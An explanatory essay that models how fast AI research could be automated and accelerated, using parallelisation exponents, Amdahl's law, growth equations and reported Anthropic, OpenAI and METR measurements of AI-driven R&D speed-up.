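On difficult reasoning problems, one long chain of reasoning often makes better use of a fixed number of tokens than many shorter attempts. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) compared longer chains with majority voting, in which a model makes many shorter attempts and submits its most common answer. With equal numbers of tokens, the longer chains did better on all four sets of mathematics problems. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that on PhD-level science questions, voting stopped helping, but longer chains continued to improve until they no longer fit in the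 model's context window. When they made their model keep thinking as it was about to stop, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, though with 30 problems that is only about two more correct answers.

Ghosal and colleagues, in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), found that when they kept telling models to continue thinking, accuracy first rose and then fell. With the same compute budget, voting among separate attempts did better than extending a single chain of thought too far.

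The two methods also work well together. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training had raised the score of its model R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71% on the same 2024 competition. The model learned to write much longer chains, although the training probably improved its reasoning in other ways too. Voting among 64 attempts then raised the score to 86.7%.

Independent attempts help most when something can check the answers. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

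1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of being correct, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of including at least one correct answer. A program that can recognise a correct answer will almost certainly find one. Majority voting may do much worse. If 5% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

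In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed the benefit of checking answers, using real programming problems with automatic tests. Their model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each, and 56% when it had 250 attempts and only one had to pass. The second figure would be far higher if every attempt at every problem had an independent 15.9% chance of success, but some problems are much harder than others, and a model often fails at them in the same way each time. Without automatic checks, voting and other ways of choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

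In principle, checking can even replace sequential work. Suppose a circuit contains 30 gates in a row. You could guess all 30 outputs instead of calculating them in order, then have 30 processors check at the same time whether each guess fits the one before it. But covering every combination takes 2³⁰ sets of guesses, or about a billion, and each additional gate doubles that number. For 300 gates, the number has 91 digits. A model that reasons well can guess far better than chance, but if it has almost no chance of getting a long argument right in one attempt, even a million attempts may not be enough.

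## How far AI research can be done by many systems at once

A company with an AI system that can do good AI research can run as many copies of the system as the company's chips allow. But a million copies won't necessarily do a million times as much research, because some will repeat each other's work, others will have to wait for results, and all will need chips to test their ideas.

### The parallelisation exponent

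Growth models describe this loss with the parallelisation exponent, λ. If N researchers work at the same time, the amount of research they do each month is proportional to N^λ. At λ = 1, nothing is lost. At λ = 0.5, 100 researchers do only 10 times as much as one, so they need ten years to finish what one person could do in a hundred.

| λ | Output from 100 times as many researchers | Output from a million times as many |
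|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 31,623 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 32 times |

Even with a low λ, output can rise without limit as systems are added. Under Amdahl's law, however, a serial bottleneck sets a maximum speed-up. If research contains such a bottleneck, a λ that fits teams of a hundred will be too high for teams of a million.

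Writers have mostly assumed a value for λ. Solomonoff and the essay *Why AI may not foom* both in effect set it at 1. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which millions of copies of John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Yudkowsky presents this as a possible position but doesn't hold it himself.

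Historical growth rates aren't enough to determine how well AI research can be done in parallel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a standard equation in which the rate of improvement in algorithms is L^λ × A^(1−β). Here L is the amount of research labour, A is the current efficiency of the algorithms, λ measures how much adding parallel labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. Historical growth rates can therefore be used to calculate only the ratio λ/β, not λ itself. The paper roughly estimates that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1.

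That result fits λ = 1 and β = 1, but it fits λ = 0.4 and β = 0.4 equally well, and the paper gives no separate figure for λ. If the number of researchers suddenly increased 100-fold, progress would at first be 100 times faster with λ = 1 and about six times faster with λ = 0.4.

It does suggest another way to measure what extra AI researchers are worth. A company that spends its research budget well will keep moving money to whatever helps most, until an extra dollar would achieve the same anywhere. Each input's share of the budget then shows how much research depends on it. If running AI researchers takes 10% of the budget, 10% more of them should increase the total research effort by about 1%, with the human staff and the chips for experiments unchanged. The method works only for small changes, and companies don't publish the share. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research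 compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share can't have been more than 1% at the start.

Improving the model may also help more than running extra copies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses older studies to estimate roughly that a one-point gain is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that rate, the improvement is equivalent to running between 11 and 120 times as many copies.

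### Teams of AI agents

Copies of an AI system have some advantages over a human team. They all start with the same training, so a company doesn't have to bring new ones up to date, and one copy can give another a complete record of its work. But they share blind spots, so once there are many copies, adding another may help less than adding a person with a different education. A company could partly correct for this by mixing different models or giving the copies different instructions.

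Controlled experiments suggest that whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using the same tools and a fixed computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different documents separately, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On web research, the best kind of team scored 9.2% higher. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

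Teams also tended to add little or do harm once a single agent could complete about 45% of a task. Coordination uses up part of the budget, and mistakes can spread. Because the budget was fixed, the experiment shows when it is better to divide computing power among several agents, but not how much a company would gain by buying more chips and adding agents, which is closer to what λ measures. None of the tasks was AI research.

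The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a widely reported result from AI research. Nine agents based on Anthropic's AI model Claude worked in parallel on a research problem and closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers had closed 23%. This is strong evidence that agents can make progress on a research problem with a numerical score. But without a comparison between nine agents and one, we can't tell how much of the gain came from working in parallel.

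### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that extra agents can't speed up the most important part of research, because new insights have to come one after another. The underlying model describes a person who uses AI agents for a task that consists of E decisions. A share ν of these decisions are novel, meaning that the agents can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to tell them. The person also checks the results, corrects mistakes and divides the task into pieces. Liang assumes that all of this work grows in proportion to the task, so the total human effort is

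H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms stand for checking, correcting and dividing. Suppose that 10% of the decisions are novel and the c terms add up to 0.05. A task with 1,000 decisions then takes 150 units of human effort, and one with 2,000 takes 300. Better agents reduce the numbers in the brackets, but unless all of them reach zero, twice the task still means twice the effort.

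Liang's simulations show the same pattern. When 30% of decisions were novel, more capable agents that caught most of their own mistakes cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total human effort still rose in proportion to the size of the task. Liang acknowledges that the simulations only show what follows from their assumptions and can't prove those assumptions.

Liang then applies Amdahl's law to science. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each of which depends on the one before, no number of agents can make science more than ten times faster. The same argument applies to recursive self-improvement, because AI systems could divide up routine engineering but would have to develop new designs and training methods in sequence. Liang's argument still allows very rapid self-improvement if it comes from faster thinking, since an AI that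 thought 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of insights in a few days.

Liang thinks the weakest assumption is that agents don't learn during a task. Suppose an agent learned so well that its chance of needing guidance was 1 at the first decision, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third, and so on. It would need guidance about 7 times in a task of 1,000 decisions and about 14 times in a task of a million. Apart from checking, human effort would then hardly grow with the length of the task. Today's models have trouble with this kind of learning, which is called continual learning.

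For recursive self-improvement, the claim that insight is sequential is an extra assumption that the equation does not support. The equation adds up the total effort without requiring the work to be done in a particular order. It also treats the decisions as roughly independent, and independent decisions are the easiest to divide among many systems. The model excludes AI systems that pursue goals of their own, yet Liang extends it to them by letting H stand for the AI's own thinking.

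AI research can probably be only partly divided among systems working at once. Suppose an improvement to AI requires ten discoveries in sequence, and each involves testing 20 ideas for a month apiece. One system testing the ideas one at a time needs 200 months. Twenty systems can test all the ideas for one discovery at once, so they need ten months, but a million systems would also need ten months. Adding systems speeds up the search for each discovery until every promising idea is being tested. After that, only faster tests, or better guesses that skip some of the steps, can save time.

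Liang's equations for teams also allow larger gains if AI helps combine people's work or if the task can grow. In one example with a fixed task of 5,000 decisions, the best team without AI has 100 people. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the best team has only 18 people and finishes just 1.8 times sooner, because combining everyone's extra output takes so much work. If AI could do the extra combining, the team would finish about 3.2 times sooner. If the task can grow, the equations imply that a team ten times larger, working on a task a hundred times larger, makes decisions ten times as fast. This is equivalent to λ = 1, so the limit depends on whether AI research has enough big projects that people or agents can divide.

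### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

AI companies have the best data on these questions, and most of the published figures are their own. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as almost completely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing data come mainly from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI systems do.

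In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates the company's research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

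Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying the solution without human help. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

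Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to judge AI work is risky. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for moderate rating errors to erase. But the index measures who does the work, not how much sooner it gets finished or how valuable it is.

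Other figures from Anthropic have the same limitation. The amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The Decoder reports that the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The extra code also made human review the new bottleneck.

Claude seems strongest where someone has already defined the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude matches skilled people at well-specified experiments but is weaker at choosing goals. The gap may be narrowing. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

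In one Anthropic survey, staff typically reported that Claude had brought a fourfold gain in their productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses this figure for a rough test. Spread over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain comes to about 9% per point. The paper estimates that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips only if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Its authors think the gain per point has been rising and say it could pass that threshold soon.

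Staff surveys are a poor basis for such calculations. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the size of its staff survey, the wording of its questions and the conclusions the company drew from it. In an earlier METR trial from 2025, which Liang cites, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some tasks chosen at random. The programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their own productivity.

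### How much faster progress has become

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in that card. In the later card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, Anthropic estimated it at about 1.7 times.

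The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and found that Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is higher than the Haiku card's estimate because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. After accounting for other uncertainties, METR estimated overall that the pace on well-defined tasks had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

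METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The two findings are therefore compatible, because overall progress may have doubled even if AI alone did not double it.

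Most of this gain came from people using AI as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

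The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. The finding also surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of Byrnes, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

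Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

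METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would halt this progress within the next 12 months. That is some evidence against the idea that research is about to reach a sequential limit. But METR had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in its conclusion.

### OpenAI and an independent test

OpenAI's account of its own research is similar to Anthropic's. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Even when its agents succeeded at tasks lasting four to eight hours, a person had to step in more than half the time. OpenAI aims to have an AI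 researcher by March 2028.

Open-ended research is harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit Anthropic's description of Claude as better at carrying out experiments than at deciding what is worth doing. If that is the main weakness, running a thousand more agents would get much more engineering done, but people would also have a thousand more results to judge.

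### Much automation, less acceleration

At Anthropic, AI does all or a large part of more than 90% of research tasks, yet progress is only about twice as fast as before. Amdahl's law shows how both can be true. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all, and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If 90% of the work were done 2.25 times as fast, research overall would be twice as fast. Even if that 90% were done 12 times as fast, research overall would be less than six times as fast. These figures are only illustrations, because the index rates tasks and may not reflect how long each one takes.

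Slow human work is only one possible explanation. Agents may spend much of their time on experiments that add little and that nobody would have bothered to run before. They may also have too few chips to test their ideas. Or improvements may be getting harder to find, in which case some of the extra research went into keeping up the old pace.

The gap doesn't show that λ is low. If the agents had increased Anthropic's effective research workforce tenfold and progress had doubled, λ would be about 0.3. If they had only doubled the effective workforce, λ would be 1. To tell which is closer, we would need to know how many agents do the work of one researcher, and the count of 30,000 agents doesn't measure that.

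The gap also doesn't show that the acceleration will stay modest. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the speed-up to tenfold, but if it did 99%, the limit would be a hundredfold. So the last few tasks that people do can hold back more progress than all the earlier ones, and automating them could suddenly speed up research. But long training runs and experiments that depend on each other's results would still take time. METR's comparison of two periods can't show whether the pace will keep rising as more tasks are automated.

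A company could measure λ much more directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power at random, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could use AI agents instead. It might give the same research problems to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, first with a fixed supply of chips for experiments and then with a supply that grew with the group. If the larger groups did much better only in the second case, a shortage of chips would be limiting progress. If they did little better in either case, the limit would be the difficulty of dividing up the research.

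## What growth models assume about the algorithm and the hardware

Measuring λ would be worth the expense, because the usual growth model predicts that AI progress will speed up only if λ is high enough. The model is a one-line equation with no term for a special algorithm, but it assumes that AI systems can do AI research and can divide up the work. Both assumptions resemble parts of the premise that recursive self-improvement requires a single general algorithm that exploits parallel hardware.

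### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the original version in 1995 to explain technological progress, and Ord describes how recent writers adapted it to AI. It is the equation behind the ratio λ/β above, rewritten as a growth rate:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency (how much work AI software gets out of each chip), L is the number of human researchers, and c sets the overall speed. As before, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by about 0.71, so progress keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays fixed.

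Now suppose AI systems can do all the research as well as people can. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and so can the same chips once the software is twice as efficient. If H is the amount of hardware, research labour is S × H, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × (S × H)^λ × S^(−β)

Better software now adds researchers, but it also uses up the easier ideas. With H fixed, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which then produces more than one further doubling if r is above 1.

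A modest difference in λ can change the outcome completely. In this example β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes one year:

| λ | r | Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 13.9 years | 41.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.15 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At λ = 0.7, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into about 7.7 years.

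Adding chips once makes progress faster but doesn't change r. At λ = 0.7, doubling H makes software improve about 1.6 times as fast, but whether growth speeds up or slows down still depends on λ and β. Hardware that keeps growing has a larger effect. At λ = 0.4, software efficiency would eventually grow four times as fast as the hardware. If humans did the research instead, software efficiency would eventually grow only 0.8 times as fast as the number of researchers. So automation could greatly speed up progress even with r below 1.

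S measures how efficiently AI systems can do research, so the systems in this model become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to make themselves smarter.

### How uncertain r is

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated this loop with a fixed supply of computing power. They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress slows rapidly at the low end and explodes at the high end. Since λ normally can't exceed 1, an r of 3.6 requires β to be below about 0.28.

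Their simulation lowers r as software approaches its limits, so even a fast explosion eventually slows down. They expect a significant acceleration, greater than sceptics predict but less than the extremely rapid and sustained growth that others predict. But they say "guesswork and subjective judgement" significantly influence the results.

Earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all gave a substantial probability that r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that these estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models. One problem is that hardware grew throughout the period they cover. If many software gains depended on larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, r may be lower for a company whose supply of chips is fixed.

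### Turning chips into researchers

The model sets research labour equal to S × H, which assumes that someone already has an algorithm that can turn computing power into research. Without such an algorithm, all the labour is human, and if the staff is fixed, the growth rate in the example above falls by about 29% with each doubling of efficiency.

The assumption that more chips can run more copies of an equally capable AI researcher is weaker than the scaling claim in the argument for a single algorithm. That claim requires one system to perform better as it gets more chips. The copies don't need to exchange data at every step, so the communication limits on a large training run don't apply to them.

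This is still a strong assumption, because a discovery that halves the cost of training a model doesn't necessarily make the model cheaper to run, so it may not add any AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore separates training costs from running costs in one version of its growth model, where progress in reducing either helps reduce the other.

More computing power may also fail to produce more research. The same paper describes a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. If most AI research were like this, extra computing power would add much less labour than S × H implies. But the test covered one task, and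 the agents' results came from a single run, so this evidence is only preliminary.

The supply of chips may also influence which algorithms researchers find. Companies that keep buying chips have little reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs. A company with fixed hardware would have good reason to look for them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A software explosion may therefore depend less on larger runs than past progress has, although nobody has measured how many good small-scale methods remain to be found.

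### Dividing up the research

The parameter λ represents the model's assumption about parallel work. If λ were zero, adding AI researchers would achieve nothing, and progress would slow as quickly as it does with a fixed human staff. But progress can accelerate even if λ is well below 1. If β is 0.2, for example, a λ of 0.3 is enough. A critic therefore has to show that research divides up badly compared with how fast ideas get harder to find.

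The model holds λ constant as the workforce grows. If a serial bottleneck lowered λ instead, the acceleration would end once λ fell below β, though the explosion might still last long enough to matter.

The model also doesn't distinguish between adding researchers and making them faster. If an improvement lets each AI researcher think twice as fast on the same hardware, a company could get twice as much thinking done each month without dividing the research among more researchers. If every efficiency gain took this form and experiments sped up equally, λ would in effect be 1, and a β of 0.5 would give an r of 2. In practice, many efficiency gains let a company serve more copies at once without making any of them twice as fast. But because some gains could make each copy faster, a low λ for teams doesn't settle what better software could achieve.

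### Automating every task

Growth models assume generality when they assume that AI can do all the research. If AI automates only 90% of the work, and nothing can speed up or replace the remaining 10%, Amdahl's law again limits the speed-up to tenfold. If staffing stayed fixed, even that speed-up wouldn't last. With β = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in software efficiency makes further progress ten times harder, which returns research to its original pace.

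A similar limit can apply to the software that the research improves. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, and AI can reduce only $90 million of that. Even if AI eliminates the entire $90 million, the run still costs $10 million, a tenth of the original. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help more with some algorithms than with others, which could cause "growth spurts" that end when the unimproved parts become the main expense. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed, perfecting it can only double its speed.

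The tenfold limit depends on the remaining 10% staying fixed. AI could help people do those tasks faster, or a company could choose methods that need fewer of them. The automated share could also keep growing. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to singular growth within six years. This result includes progress outside software and the extra research a growing economy can pay for, so it doesn't show that software could explode on fixed hardware.

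The AI also only needs to be general across AI research tasks. In a version of the model that separates research skills from broader abilities, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that algorithmic progress can accelerate without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

### One algorithm or many

The equation does not require the software to be a single algorithm. A collection of specialised systems, like Drexler's services, would also satisfy it if together they could do all the work. S can rise when any of them becomes more efficient.

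*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures capability as a weighted average, across a set of research tasks, of how far the lowest cost of doing each task has fallen. The lowest cost for each task could come from a different system, so the measure does not assume a single general algorithm.

The algorithm doesn't have to be simple either. A program with thousands of separately designed parts would count the same as a program of 300 lines if both did the same research at the same cost. Hanson may be right that progress depends on thousands of small insights. The equation would still apply, but c could be lower or β higher, and growth might never accelerate.

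Burtsev also shows that self-improvement can depend on several groups that help each other. Burtsev's model calculates how much further improvement each gain produces, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to another 0.6 units there and 0.5 units at the other. Either laboratory's gains alone would shrink from 1 unit to 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, but their combined gains would grow from 1 unit to 1.1, then 1.21, and so on.

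The linked groups in this model are research organisations, but the same arithmetic would apply to two of Drexler's services that improved each other, even if neither could sustain the process alone. Burtsev doesn't estimate these numbers for real laboratories, so the model shows only that such a network is possible.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

The standard model has no separate term for experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. If hardware is fixed, a growing number of AI researchers have to share the same chips for experiments. They might make up for this by designing better tests or learning more from small ones. But if important ideas need large tests, most of the additional researchers will be waiting for chips.

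The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of experiment compute if σ is above 1, but compute eventually limits research if σ is below 1. For example, if σ is 0.5 and labour and compute start out equally important, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the total research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a software explosion requires in each case. Rewritten with λ and β, their conditions are:

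| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Here γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures the importance of experiment compute. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the middle condition holds only if γ is below about 0.29. The bottom condition is much harder to meet. If ideas got easier to find as software improved, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

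They estimated σ from how companies respond to prices, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and companies buy much more of it per employee, this suggests that compute can easily replace labour.

This method gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute relative to wages halved. Labour could also replace compute as easily as compute replaces labour, and a software explosion would be possible if λ exceeded β.

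The alternative estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates conflict because one uses total experiment compute and the other uses the number of experiments that compute allows near the scale of the largest models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, an experiment at their scale costs ten times as much. Actual prices moved similarly, with compute becoming much cheaper relative to wages and large experiments becoming more expensive. Labour's share of spending fell over the same period. If compute is the right measure, companies spent a larger share on an input that had become cheaper, so it was probably replacing labour. If experiments are the right measure,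 companies spent a larger share on an input that had become more expensive, so labour probably couldn't replace it.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The estimate of 2.58 uses somewhat better data. But adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the model behind that estimate were correct.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much compute for experiments as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and experiments used the other 90%. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant,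 but if it changed over time, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be badly wrong.

The figures also come from a period when humans did nearly all the research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI will be no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI were better, a company could learn more from the same chips. The gain would depend on the algorithm, since some algorithms' advantages barely show up in small runs.

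### The time each round takes

The standard equation assumes that every software improvement immediately produces more AI researchers. But a company has to build, test and install the new software, and sometimes train a new model, before its AI researchers can benefit. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and it makes a large difference when growth is very fast.

In the example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, software efficiency under the standard equation reaches about 48 million times its starting level after seven and a half years and becomes infinite less than three months later. If the company upgrades its AI researchers only every six months, efficiency reaches about 3,400 times its starting level after seven and a half years. It still grows faster than exponentially, because λ is greater than β, but it never becomes infinite.

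Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example. Ord proves that the gains from those rounds must also add up without limit, and that larger gains can't make up for rounds that don't shorten fast enough. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast, but the rounds take infinite time in total, so growth isn't singular. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to capability, growth is singular, although each gain is smaller than the one before.

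In practice, Ord expects the rounds to stop getting shorter at some point. An explosion might begin at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds reached their minimum length, growth could settle into a much faster exponential, and it would slow later as the software approached its limits. A long rise in growth rates would therefore not necessarily mean that singular growth was coming.

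Burtsev's model has a similar limit. If each gain leads to a gain 1.1 times as large in the next development cycle, and a cycle takes six months, extra researchers or chips can't make the gains grow faster than about 21% a year unless they shorten the cycle.

### Whether the present feedback is strong enough

The threshold of 15% per point mentioned earlier comes from a condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The condition multiplies three quantities, and progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips only if the result is greater than 1:

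returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability

Based on past models, the paper estimates that doubling software efficiency raises the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. With r at about 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep progress from slowing, so each point gained has to raise research effort by about 15%.

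The standard model sets labour equal to S × H, so doubling software efficiency (S) doubles labour. At the 9% per point derived from Anthropic's staff survey, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%, so the present feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's progress can still have sped up, as METR found, because AI can help accelerate progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining.

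The true figure could be lower, because staff productivity is only one part of research. It could also be higher for the newest models, because 9% is an average since February 2025.

The conclusion is also sensitive to the estimate of r, which depends on how fast software has been improving. The paper lists several figures for this. If research inputs triple each year, as it assumes, its formula gives the following thresholds:

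| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Increase in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Under the estimate for small runs, which may be more relevant to a company that can't add chips, the present feedback would be far too weak. So the conclusion that there is no self-sustaining acceleration yet is a reasonable best guess but could easily be wrong. Companies could narrow the range by publishing how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments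 and AI researchers.

Even if software feedback remains too weak by itself, money could strengthen it. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these help produce better AI. The paper shows that these economic loops could push the total above 1, though probably more slowly. This route doesn't require a single algorithm either, but it depends on AI that keeps improving, or keeps doing more research, as companies add parallel hardware.
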